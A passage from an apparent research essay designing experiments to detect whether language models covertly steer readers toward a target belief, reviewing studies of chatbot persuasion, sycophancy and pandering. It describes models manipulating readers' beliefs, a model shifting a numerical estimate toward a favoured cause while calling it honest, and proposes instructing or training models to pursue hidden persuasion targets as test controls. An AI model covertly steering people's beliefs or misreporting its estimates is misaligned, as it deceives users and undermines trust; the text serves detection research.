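Noise in a reader's stated belief can also make the model correct by the wrong amount. Suppose a reader's steady belief is 74 percent but they happen to say 80. A model aiming at 60 percent would write an essay that multiplies the odds by 0.375, which would leave this reader at 52 percent. Because the model corrected for the stated belief, the experimenter should judge the text against that number, and judge the final belief against a better estimate of where the reader started.

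### The ends of the scale

A rating of 98 percent can be off by at most 2 points upward, but by much more downward. Noise near either end of the scale therefore tends to push ratings toward the middle, which again resembles convergence. Short scales have a cruder version of this problem, since a reader who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale can't move up at all, and a favourable essay will seem to move only readers who started lower.

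Log-odds remove the ceiling, but a rating of 100 percent has infinite log-odds. The experimenter could replace it with 99 percent, which has log-odds of 4.6, or with 99.9 percent, which has 6.9. People often say "100 percent" when they mean "almost certain", so neither choice is clearly right, and a few such answers can change the fitted slope a lot. It is safer to avoid extreme starting beliefs, let people enter decimals or odds such as "1 in 500", and check that the conclusion holds under different replacements for 0 and 100. The five starting beliefs proposed earlier, from 17 to 92 percent, leave some room at both ends, but swapping essays can still push a reader close to 100 percent. The essay meant for the reader at 17 percent should multiply the odds by 7.4. If it does the same for the reader at 92 percent, the final belief is 98.8 percent, and rounding that to the nearest whole number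 changes its log-odds by about 0.2.

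## Other causes of the same pattern and the controls that separate them

Suppose a model's essays reassure readers who doubt the bridge and alarm readers who trust it, and that swapping the essays moves the readers' beliefs further apart. The essays compensate for starting beliefs, but the model may not be aiming at a fixed belief. It could be correcting what it sees as errors, answering every strong view with the opposite one, or copying the way mediators and teachers write. It could also be following a habit that doesn't depend on the reader, or trying to get the reader to do something. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes the prompt. Nobody seems to have run all the controls on a language model, so most of the designs below are proposals, though several resemble experiments that researchers have run.

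### Correcting errors toward the truth

A model that assigns a 60 percent probability to the bridge being safe, and writes to make readers' beliefs accurate, will produce the same essays as a model that steers readers toward 60 percent for some other reason. Both compensate fully, but the error-correcting model's target belief depends on the evidence, so it should change when the evidence does.

To test whether the belief the model steers readers toward changes with the evidence, the experimenter can invent a bridge, so that the model has no prior information about it, and attach inspection documents to each request. The documents support a 30 percent chance that the bridge is safe in some runs and a 90 percent chance in others, while the readers stay the same. The table gives the factor by which each essay should multiply the reader's odds.

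| Writer | Documents support | Reader at 20% | Reader at 80% | Push is zero for a reader at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at 60% | 30% | ×6 | ×0.375 | 60% |
| Aims at 60% | 90% | ×6 | ×0.375 | 60% |
| Corrects errors | 30% | ×1.71 | ×0.107 | 30% |
| Corrects errors | 90% | ×36 | ×2.25 | 90% |

When the documents support an estimate of 90 percent, a model that corrects errors writes an alarming essay for a reader at 80 percent, while a model that steers readers toward 60 percent writes a reassuring one. If the crossing point, where the essays switch from alarming to reassuring, moves with the documents, the model is correcting errors, but if it stays at 60 percent, the documents aren't setting its target.

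The crossing point might also move only part of the way, say from 45 to 75 percent. This could happen with a model that corrects errors but only partly believes the documents, or with a model that has a mixture of aims. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to ask the model for its own estimate, in a separate copy of the prompt that mentions no reader, and compare the crossing point with that estimate.

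Models tend to accept what they have just read. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested two models on questions they could answer correctly on their own, after showing them a passage with a wrong answer. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, one was right only 8.2 percent of the time and the other 12.0 percent. The form of the evidence also affects how much models respond to it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models evidence about a biased coin and asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. When three smaller models saw a list of 64 tosses, their estimates moved by only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32 points for each point of difference in the share of heads. When the prompt stated the counts or the rate, the estimates mostly moved by 0.5 to 1 point. The bridge documents should therefore contain sentences like "of 100 bridges with these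 inspection results, 90 were safe" instead of a long list of results.

Li and colleagues also found that two equal estimates can differ in how easily new evidence moves them. Across their nine models, a list of 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of the same 64 carried the weight of 9 to 151. So a model might report 90 percent after reading the documents and then abandon that estimate as soon as a reader disagrees. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7 percent of cases when someone tried to persuade it with relevant information, which gives some reason to worry about this.

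Suppose the reader's opinion draws the model's estimate a fraction *c* of the way toward the reader, in log-odds. An error-correcting model then writes essays with

push = (1 − *c*) × (log-odds supported by the documents − starting log-odds)

If *c* is one half, the slope is −0.5 instead of −1, but the push is still zero for a reader who agrees with the documents. The crossing point is therefore a better guide than the slope in this control.

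The model's own estimate can be biased too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and came down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. A model that steers readers toward 60 percent might likewise report 60 percent as its own estimate, and would then seem to be honestly correcting errors. To check for this, the experimenter can present the same documents with the bridge renamed as a dam. If the model estimates 90 percent for the dam and 60 percent for the bridge, something other than the evidence is affecting its estimate.

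A sentence like "the inspection records put the chance at 90 percent" could also correct the beliefs of every reader who trusts it, even if the model didn't tailor it to them, but the fixed-text condition would reveal this.

### A habit of balance

Some writers respond to any strong opinion by arguing the other side. If such a writer argues harder against more extreme views, the push is roughly −*b* times the reader's starting log-odds, where *b* is a positive number. The slope is negative, as it is for a writer with a target, and the push is zero for a reader at 50 percent. This is so close to the zero point of the writer aiming at 60 percent that few experiments could measure the difference in their effects. For a reader at 55 percent, the writer aiming at 60 percent would multiply the odds by 1.23, and a writer who cancels every opinion completely would multiply them by 0.82.

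A target far from 50 percent is much easier to distinguish from a habit of balance. If the experimenter suspects that a model steers readers toward 90 percent, they can test it with a reader at 75 percent. A model with that target would multiply this reader's odds by 3, while the balancing writer would divide them by 3. The experimenter can't choose a model's target but can repeat the test on many claims. A habit of balance should put every crossing point near 50 percent, so crossing points that vary between claims, with some far from 50 percent, would be evidence against it.

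Restating the claim tests whether the model is just drawn to a particular number. Suppose half of the readers give the chance that the bridge is *unsafe*. For those readers, a model that steers people toward a belief about the bridge should have a crossing point at 40 percent, while a model that favors 60 because it sounds sensible will still have one at 60.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models for something like this habit. They first made each model pick a side on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a basic income. Then, in new conversations, users who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it backed and how strongly. Half the difference between the scores for the two users' replies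 measures how far the model follows its user. A result of 4 means the model always takes the user's side, 0 means both users get the same verdict, and −4 means it argues against whatever the user thinks, which Pradhan and colleagues call contrarianism.

None of the six models was contrarian. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer were the most even-handed, reaching no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. They seem to have given both users both sides, which isn't compensation, so a habit of balance is a less likely explanation for a compensatory pattern than it first appears. The scores are also mild evidence against steering toward the middle, because a model that did so would also have scored below zero. But the scores are averages over many questions, with one prompt wording for each situation, so a model could still have pushed against its users on a few questions.

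Models criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies when it conflicted with the side they had picked, and in 16 percent when it matched. A habit of balance alone would produce similar rates. The difference looks more like error correction, except that the user's "error" is disagreeing with the model on a question that has no correct answer. In the document control, an opinion could therefore set the crossing point as easily as a fact could.

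### Imitating a kind of writer

A model may compensate because the prompt resembles a request to a teacher, which makes a teacher's reply the most likely continuation. A good teacher encourages hesitant pupils and slows down overconfident ones. Mediators also compensate, by calming one side of a dispute and unsettling the other.

The experimenter can vary the described author while keeping the readers and documents the same. The author might be a mediator, a campaigner for keeping the bridge open, a campaigner for closing it, or someone with no obvious stake, such as a retired postman. If imitation explains the pattern, the mediator's essays should cross zero near the middle, each campaigner should favour one side whoever is reading, and the postman's essays may not vary with the reader. If the crossing point is 60 percent for all four authors, imitating a particular kind of writer is a poor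 explanation.

However, a job title can act as an instruction. Giannouris and colleagues left the institutional role out of their neutral prompts for this reason, since an "enrolment specialist" usually wants more enrolments. A model that adopts a campaigner's target may only have understood the prompt. Describing the author can also hide how the model would otherwise write. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models for the strongest case for a given side, the models complied almost completely, scoring an average of 3.87 out of 4 and showing almost no trace of their own positions. The disappearance of a crossing point at 60 percent when a model writes as a campaigner is therefore weak evidence of how it writes ordinary essays. Essays written as the postman or with no described author are more useful comparisons.

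Comparing a model before and after chat training would help show where the pattern comes from. Before that training, the model only continues documents, so the prompt could be a letter from the reader followed by the heading of a reply. The experimenter should give the chat-trained version both this document and an ordinary conversation, because the format alone might change the essay.

If the version from before chat training compensates just as strongly and toward the same belief as the later version, learning to predict human writing was enough to produce the pattern. If only the later version compensates, chat training contributed something. It may have rewarded essays for their effect on raters, or taught the model to write as one particular character who compensates, but this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. The earlier version may also be worse at working out what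 the reader believes, which the experimenter can check by having it complete a sentence stating the reader's estimate.

### Writing without regard to effect

Essays addressed to worried people tend to be reassuring. A model could learn this association without representing how reassurance affects a worried person, much as it can learn that letters beginning "Dear Sir" end with "Yours faithfully".

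To test whether the compensation is a habit or depends on the essay's expected effect, the experimenter can remove that effect. In one version, the prompt explains that nobody will read the essay because a program will count its words and then delete it. In another, the reader is a simple program that reports 20 percent whatever it receives. The slope should fall to zero in both versions if the compensation depends on the expected effect, and persist if it is a habit.

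The result would be hard to interpret if the model put less work into an essay that nobody reads, because weak arguments flatten the slope whether or not the compensation was a habit. The experimenter should check that the essays contain as much evidence as before, and count only a change in how that evidence depends on the reader. The model might also suspect that someone will read its essay. If compensation survives, that is only modest evidence of a habit, because a tendency that training produced for its effect on readers could persist when there is no reader. People similarly swear at their computers, although they learned to swear at people who can hear them.

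In a better version, every essay has a real reader, but someone else requests it. Suppose that someone who is 20 percent sure of a claim requests an essay for a sister who is 80 percent sure. With a target of 60 percent, a model writing for its effect on the sister should multiply the odds by 0.375, while a model responding to the requester's opinion should multiply them by 6.

Small changes in the described situation can measurably change how models respond. Pradhan and colleagues presented the same questions either as something another person had asked the user or as a decision the user was facing. For example, the user had either been asked whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, or was sitting in a plane that had just landed. When the decision was the user's own, the models followed the user's lean less, by half a point on average, while the influence of the models'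 own positions stayed about the same. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that the higher stakes explain the difference. The experiment suggests that models would respond to the kind of change these controls make, though it doesn't show that they predicted the effects of their advice.

### The reader who is already at the target

A reader who is already 60 percent sure needs no push, so a model aiming at 60 percent need not argue. An essay with three strong arguments on each side also has a push of zero, so the experimenter should record the total amount of evidence as well as the balance. If the model plainly described the bridge to the reader at 60 percent and argued at length to everyone else, that would fit an aim at 60 percent very well.

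This condition is close to a formal definition of intention. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted without being able to affect it. The test is whether some other action becomes at least as good once the outcome is held fixed at the value the original action would have produced. If so, the person was acting to affect that outcome.

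Suppose a model gains 10 units of value if a doubter's belief ends at 60 percent, and loses 1 unit for arguing. A persuasive essay that moves the doubter to 60 percent is worth 9, and a plain one that leaves the doubter unmoved is worth 0. If the doubter's final belief is fixed at 60 percent whatever the model writes, the plain essay is worth 10 and the persuasive one is still worth 9, so the model no longer has a reason to persuade. By this definition, the model wrote the persuasive essay to affect the belief. If the model instead gained its 10 units from writing in a reassuring tone, and only the persuasive essay had that tone, the essays would be worth 9 and 0 whether or not the belief was fixed.

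A model with two aims complicates the test. Suppose it values the reader holding the target belief at 10 units and the reader being calm at another 10, and that a reassuring essay achieves both. If the reader already holds the belief, the essay is still useful for calming them, so the model keeps arguing even though the belief was one of its aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by fixing several outcomes at once and looking for the smallest set that removes the reason to act. The experimenter would similarly need some readers who already hold the target belief and are also calm.

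*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises the definition so that nobody can intend an outcome they believe they can't influence. This supports the control with the unchangeable reader, since a model that accepts the description of that reader can't intend to change the reader's belief. The paper also proposes a version that doesn't require knowing what the system values, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the behaviour changes.

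Short exchanges with GPT-4 illustrate this. In one, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at a banana. The apple case is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that GPT-4 stops hinting once the user names any fruit. But these are single exchanges with an old model that had an explicit goal, so they demonstrate the method and don't show how often models have such aims.

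In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily, but taking the test literally would mean concluding that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user how to make explosives. Similarly, telling a model that the reader is "already 60 percent sure" could change more than the reader's distance from the target. The unrelated belief about the museum helps check for this. If the model stops arguing when told that the reader is 60 percent sure of the bridge, but not when told that the reader is 60 percent sure the museum will open on time, the number itself isn't responsible.

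A reader who starts at the target may not stay there, because a careless essay could move them away. The experimenter can test whether the model guards against this by requiring every essay to mention a newly discovered crack. If the model is keeping the reader at 60 percent, it should add enough reassurance to cancel the crack's effect. If the experimenter tells the model in the prompt that this reader will report 60 percent whatever the essay contains, the extra reassurance should disappear.

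### Getting the reader to do something

The goal in the banana game was to get the user to say something, not to believe something. A chatbot could similarly be trying to get a purchase, a signature or a high rating, and influence the reader's beliefs only as a means to that. Some actions require moderate confidence in a claim. Suppose a model is trying to get people to donate toward a new inspection of a bridge. Someone who is sure that the bridge is safe sees no need for an inspection, and someone who is sure that it is unsafe wants it closed. To raise money from both, the model would have to make the first person less confident that the bridge is safe and the second more confident. It would then show full two-sided compensation even though its aim is a donation.

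Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem with infants. A toddler who points at a toy may want the adult to understand, or may only want the toy. Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010), in *Infants Communicate in Order to Be Understood*, tested children of 18, 24 and 30 months by having an adult misunderstand their requests. The children corrected the misunderstanding even when they got what they wanted anyway, which they would have had no reason to do if they had cared only about the toy.

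A version for language models would vary the reader's belief and action separately. Some readers would donate by accident, for example by ticking the wrong box on a form, and others would reach the target belief without donating. The table shows whether the model should keep arguing in its next message in each case.

| Reader | Model aiming at a 60% belief | Model aiming at a donation |
|---|---|---|
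| 20% sure, hasn't donated | Keeps arguing | Keeps arguing |
| 20% sure, donated by accident | Keeps arguing | Stops |
| 60% sure, hasn't donated | Stops | Keeps arguing |
| 60% sure, has donated | Stops | Stops |

The donation has to be final, and the prompt should make clear that nobody will ask for another. Otherwise a model that aims at donations would have reason to correct the reader's belief before the next appeal. The design also needs readers whose belief is at 80 percent, because a model that keeps arguing with the accidental donor at 20 percent might just have a habit of correcting people who sound too pessimistic.

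For chatbots, the reader action most worth testing is probably approval. The reader could write that they have already given the conversation the highest rating and can't change it. If the model then stops compensating even though the reader's belief is still at 20 percent, it was probably writing to get a high rating.

### Which state of the reader stays steady

Even if the model is trying to keep a state of mind steady, that state could be the reader's trust in engineers, calm, or agreement with experts rather than belief that the bridge is safe. These usually go together, so essays aimed at one will tend to stabilise the others.

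Marken's online demonstration *Control of Size* (2014) has the same problem in a simpler form. The computer changes the height of a rectangle, and the player moves the mouse to change the width so that the rectangle stays the same "size" as a circle. But "size" could mean area or perimeter, and the player may not know which one they are using. For each candidate, the program computes

*S* = 1 − (observed variance / expected variance)

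where the expected variance is how much the quantity would vary if nobody controlled it. Perfect control scores 1 and no control scores about 0, so the scale differs from the one Powers used, on which control gave negative scores.

Suppose the rectangle starts at 10 by 10, and the player keeps its area at exactly 100. At heights of 8, 10 and 12.5, the width must be 12.5, 10 and 8, so the perimeter is 41, 40 and 41. If the width had stayed at 10, the perimeter would have been 36, 40 and 45. The score is 1 for area and 0.98 for perimeter, and any clumsiness with the mouse would hide that difference. With heights of 5, 10 and 20, the perimeter is 50, 40 and 50, and its score falls to 0.86. Larger disturbances therefore make it easier to see which quantity the player is controlling.

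Plotting width against height also helps show whether the player is holding the area or the perimeter constant. A constant area gives a curve, because the width must halve when the height doubles, whereas a constant perimeter gives a straight line, because the width must shrink by a centimetre for every centimetre of extra height.

An experimenter can apply both ideas to readers. Readers' starting beliefs and feelings have to vary widely and independently, so that some are sure the bridge is safe but feel anxious about it, and others think it is probably unsafe but don't mind. A model steering readers toward a 60 percent belief that the bridge is safe should argue against the first group's confidence, while a model steering them toward calm should reassure that group. After the readers finish, the experimenter measures each state and computes its *S*, using readers who were assigned essays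 at random to estimate the expected variance. The state with the highest score is the best candidate for the one the model is steering.

If experts put the chance at 60 percent, agreeing with them and being 60 percent sure are the same state, and no analysis of the essays can separate them. The experimenter has to change the experts' figure. Keeping the inspection results the same while doing this also separates deference to experts from error correction based on the model's own reading of the evidence.

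Marken notes that a controlled quantity is hard to identify when control is poor, and a model that writes one essay without feedback may control the reader's state poorly. The test can also mislead if the model is stabilising something the experimenter didn't measure, such as how ready the reader is to keep talking, because the highest score will then go to whichever measured state correlates with it.

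### Positive controls

An experiment with all these controls might still find no compensation. The model may have no target, or the test may have missed it because the essays were too short, the raters too inconsistent or the readers too few. The experimenter can estimate how often the test misses a target by running it on models known to have one.

The easiest way to measure how often the test detects steering is to instruct a model to leave each reader 60 percent sure that the bridge is safe, without revealing this aim. Other runs would use targets of 30 and 90 percent. The people who analyse the essays shouldn't know which ones came from instructed models. The detection rate is the share of instructed runs in which the test finds compensation and puts the crossing point near the assigned target.

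In Giannouris and colleagues' experiment, the institution's goal was in the prompt and affected the wording, but a test that checked only which facts appeared would have had a detection rate close to zero.

A target model trained to persuade would better imitate an aim that nobody wrote into the prompt. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade a simulated reader about topics such as health, money and work. After each of the reader's replies, the training program asked a copy of the reader three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it now felt more open to the proposal. The persuader earned a reward when the answers became more favourable, and another for the final decision. It won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for the best of five untrained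 models and 35.8 percent for the best version trained without the step-by-step rewards.

That persuader always gains by making the reader more favourable, so it resembles the advocate and has no fixed target. A small change to the reward would give it one. If *T* is the target in log-odds and *L* is the reader's current log-odds, the reward for each turn could be

(distance of *L* from *T* before the turn) − (distance of *L* from *T* after the turn)

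The rewards over a whole conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Bringing a reader from 80 to 60 percent earns 0.98. If a reader starts at 60 percent, the total can't be higher than zero, and it is negative if the reader ends anywhere else, so the training rewards leaving that reader alone. The model might learn to exploit quirks of the simulated reader, so the experimenter should test it on other readers. Liu and colleagues found that their persuader's skill carried over to reader models that weren't used in training.

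The detection rate determines how much a result should change someone's estimate that a model has a target. Suppose the test finds 80 percent of planted targets and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of writers without one. A positive result then multiplies the odds of a target by 16, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.21. Someone who initially thought a target was 10 percent likely would raise that estimate to 64 percent after a positive result or lower it to 2 percent after a negative one. If the test found only 20 percent of planted targets, a negative result would lower the estimate only to 9 percent.

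Estimating these rates takes many runs. If the test detects 16 of 20 planted targets, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. If it gives no false alarms for 20 writers without a target, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

An explicit instruction will probably also produce much stronger compensation than a tendency nobody asked for. The experimenter can imitate a weak tendency by taking one essay in five from an instructed model and the rest from a model that doesn't compensate, which gives an average slope of about −0.2. Repeating the test with different mixtures shows how weak the compensation can get before the test usually misses it.

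The experimenter should also test models deliberately built to fit the rival explanations. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) provides a suitable standard for error correction, which is that a text should let its reader make calibrated forecasts. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, claims the reader gives a 70 percent chance turn out to be true about 70 percent of the time.) The experimenter could instruct or train one model to meet that standard, another to argue against every strong opinion, and a third to raise donations. All three should show compensation, but the test should not classify any of them as having a fixed target belief. If it misclassifies 3 of 20 error-correcting models this way, a positive result can multiply the odds of a fixed target over error correction by at most about 7.

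## What existing chatbot experiments show about converging readers

Several research teams have measured whether chatbots draw people's views together or push them apart. None set out to test for compensation, and many told the chatbot what to argue for, as the MindGames experiments did. Their results still show how easily readers can converge when the text doesn't compensate for their starting views.

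### Simulated users who drift toward the centre

In March 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch published an analysis in the *Financial Times* of how chatbots affect political views. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the chatbots discussed 61 policy topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with simulated users. Half the users came with no information about their politics, and the other half had personas built from the views of real Americans. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew users toward the centre-left, while Grok drew them toward the centre-right. Most simulated users who talked to GPT drifted slightly left, but those on the far left moved toward the centre. Hardliners on both sides became more moderate on average, even when the chatbot knew their leanings.

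It looks as if GPT and Grok each had a target belief. But much of the pattern may come from the way Burn-Murdoch worked out the users' final views. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, in a critical article for UnHerd (2026), describes the calculation as a weighted average:

final view = 0.8 × starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose political views are scored from 0 (most left-wing) to 100 (most right-wing), and a chatbot gives every user the same answer, scored 45. If a user who starts at 5 moves to 13 and one who starts at 95 moves to 85, the gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 72, even though the chatbot did not adapt its answer to either user.

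Even a sycophantic chatbot would seem to moderate its users under this formula. If it agreed with them completely, their views wouldn't change, and if it agreed only partly, their views would move toward the centre. Views can move apart only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the users' own. A user at 0 or 100 can't get a more extreme answer, so they can only stay put or become more moderate.

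To bring users to 45 under this formula, a compensating chatbot would have to give an answer of 65 to someone at 40 and an answer of 25 to someone at 50. It would sound right-wing to the user on the left of the target and left-wing to the other. Someone could check for this by sorting the chatbots' answers by the users' starting views, but the users' final views aren't enough to tell. Comparing the two halves of the experiment would also help, because a chatbot that compensated would argue harder against hardliners when it knew their leanings. Burn-Murdoch reports only that the moderation persisted.

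Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. That seems too strong, since half of the simulated users had personas. The objection to the 20 percent weight is better. Burn-Murdoch took that weight from research on models instructed to persuade people, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary answer to move everyone a fifth of the way toward it.

The weighted average also treats an answer as a position to move toward rather than as evidence. If a user is 80 percent sure of a claim and the chatbot says it is 70 percent sure, the formula lowers the user's belief to 78 percent. But a real user might take the answer as independent support and become more confident.

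A single left-right score can also hide extreme positions on individual issues. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked fairly moderate overall because extreme positions on different topics cancelled out. A model could be further left than strong Democrats on one issue and further right than strong Republicans on another. If such a model expressed its own opinions to every reader, it would pull moderates left on the first issue and right on the second, even though its average position was near the centre.

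Aldahoul and colleagues also tested human readers by randomly assigning voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot in a setting meant to inform them. These voters were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. So a chatbot can draw people toward its own position when nobody has told it to persuade them. But a chatbot could do this by stating the same opinion to everyone, without adjusting its text to each reader.

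### Chatbots that move toward the user

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, seem to have found the opposite of what Burn-Murdoch found. They had ChatGPT and Grok talk with simulated users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and report that the chatbots converged toward users' initial viewpoints in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. This figure describes movement by the chatbots, not by their readers. They reworded a later version of the abstract to make clear that the chatbots moved toward "endorsing" those viewpoints.

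Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the simulated users. It took on five political personas, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing anti-establishment activist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. Bisbee and colleagues ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The personas never stated their ideology outright, but they were told to win the chatbot over. Each simulated user ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had succeeded and another if it had given up. The rate of agreement ranged from 50 to 98 percent across the combinations.

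As a measure of sycophancy, this has two weaknesses. The user decides whether the chatbot has agreed, and a user trying to win an argument might count a polite concession as agreement. The personas' positions also aren't exact opposites. The populist believes that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, while the mainstream liberal believes that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

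The fixed questions that Bisbee and colleagues asked at the end of each conversation are better evidence. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly said no in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative persona, and in more than 85 percent of its answers to centrist and liberal personas. It was least firm with the most conservative persona, although a model correcting errors or compensating for doubts about the election should have been firmest there.

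On other questions the answers hardly depended on the user. ChatGPT gave every persona the same human causes of global warming, and both chatbots rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good in nearly all of their answers. On these topics they resembled the writer who gives everyone the same text. Someone who tested only one topic could therefore conclude that a chatbot is sycophantic, if the topic was elections, or that it ignores its readers' beliefs, if the topic was vaccines.

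Bisbee and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in 7,674 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They counted politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in each conversation from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). When the user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 units higher on average. Among conversations by the same user, the difference was 0.42 units, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between users. ChatGPT may still have been mostly imitating vocabulary, because a chatbot can repeat "illegal immigrant" while arguing for more immigration.

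This slope helps explain how both sets of results can be right. Suppose a chatbot's normal answer is 45 on the 0 to 100 scale, and it moves 32 percent of the way from there toward each user's view. It answers 61 to a user at 95 and 32 to a user at 5. Each answer is shifted toward the user's view but is still closer to the centre than the user is. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, the two users would end at about 88 and 10, so the gap between them would shrink from 90 points to 78. Bisbee and colleagues would count this chatbot as pandering, and Burn-Murdoch would count its users as moderated.

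Half of Burn-Murdoch's users gave the chatbot no political background to pander to, whereas Bisbee and colleagues' personas revealed their politics over many messages and kept arguing for their positions. A separate model read the transcripts and judged that, in most combinations of persona, tone and topic, the personas held their position in over 85 percent of conversations. Bisbee and colleagues needed users who held their positions so that any agreement would have to come from the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the chatbot's text affects a reader's final belief.

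Studies of people suggest that chatbots that agree with them can push their views apart. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people, in which agreeable chatbots made users' political attitudes more extreme. Averaging the user's view with the chatbot's would not capture this. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments moved further left and conservative users' comments moved further right, mainly among less active users, who were more likely to rely on language models to write. But people may post comments they don't quite believe, especially if a chatbot wrote them.

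A political persona also gives a chatbot information beyond the user's beliefs. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations, varying the user's politics separately from the position the user defended. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning users who defended the same position. Part of the difference between Bisbee and colleagues' liberal and conservative personas may therefore be a response to who the user seemed to be.

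### A chatbot told to aim at the midpoint

Walter (2025) gave a chatbot a target belief in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, which reports two trials with American adults and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, 811 people rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Some then spent up to six minutes talking with a chatbot instructed to move them to 4 (keep the current level of support).

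The chatbot knew each reader's starting opinion and had a separate list of arguments for each side. The list for readers who wanted less support described American aid as cheap, at about 0.35 percent of the country's yearly output. The list for readers who wanted more included the line "We pay a lot" and put the total at $175 billion. These are clear examples of text that compensates for a starting belief, since the two lists use the cost of aid to push readers in opposite directions. But Walter wrote the compensation into the prompt, so the chatbot only had to pick the right list.

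After the conversation, 32.8 percent of these readers had moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9.1 percent of those who talked to a control chatbot. Most people in both groups kept their original rating. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings fell from 1.86 points to 1.58 in the first group and rose from 1.80 to 1.84 in the control group. An effect was still present in a survey about a month later, which Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

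The control chatbot had instructions to validate people's opinions and stop them from changing. It may therefore have prevented some of the drift toward the middle that happens when people answer the same question twice, which would exaggerate the effect of the other chatbot. Walter also excluded everyone who started at 4, because the chatbot would have needed instructions to keep them there. That was sensible for a study of depolarisation, but it removed the readers whom a model steering toward 4 should not push either way.

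The second trial tested whether the tailoring made a difference. Participants rated whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some then talked to the chatbot, and others to a person who would earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind. A third group read a fixed list of five arguments for immigration and five against. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list.

| What readers received | Readers | Fall in distance from the midpoint (scale points) | 95% interval |
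|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation | 287 | 0.144 | 0.027 to 0.261 |
| Conversation with a paid persuader | 283 | 0.095 | −0.032 to 0.223 |
| Same text for everyone | 277 | 0.243 | 0.121 to 0.364 |

The difference between the effects of the fixed text and the chatbot was 0.10 points in favour of the text, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.07 points in favour of the chatbot to 0.27 in favour of the text. So even if the chatbot compensated for its readers' opinions, this probably produced less than a tenth of a point more convergence than reading the text did.

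A fixed text could move both sides toward the midpoint because people tend to know the arguments for their own side already, so the arguments they learn from a balanced list are mostly against it. In Walter's data, readers who said they had learned more also moved further toward the midpoint. This is ball-in-the-bowl convergence, in which readers' prior knowledge determines which way they move and the writer doesn't have to adapt the text to them. Walter suggests that the chatbot's extra arguments contained little new information, since conversations with more arguments moved people less, although this is only a correlation.

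The human persuaders' own opinions are consistent with this explanation. They had seen both lists, and their opinions ended 0.12 points closer to the midpoint even though their task was to change someone else's mind. Talking with an opponent may also have contributed.

Some of the movement in all the groups may also be regression to the mean. Nobody in the trial started at the midpoint, so a person who wavered between 3 and 4 could enter only by answering 3, and would seem to have become more moderate if they answered 4 the second time. Without a group that read nothing relevant, we can't tell how much of the 0.243 points came from the text. But random assignment makes the comparison between the text and the chatbot more reliable.

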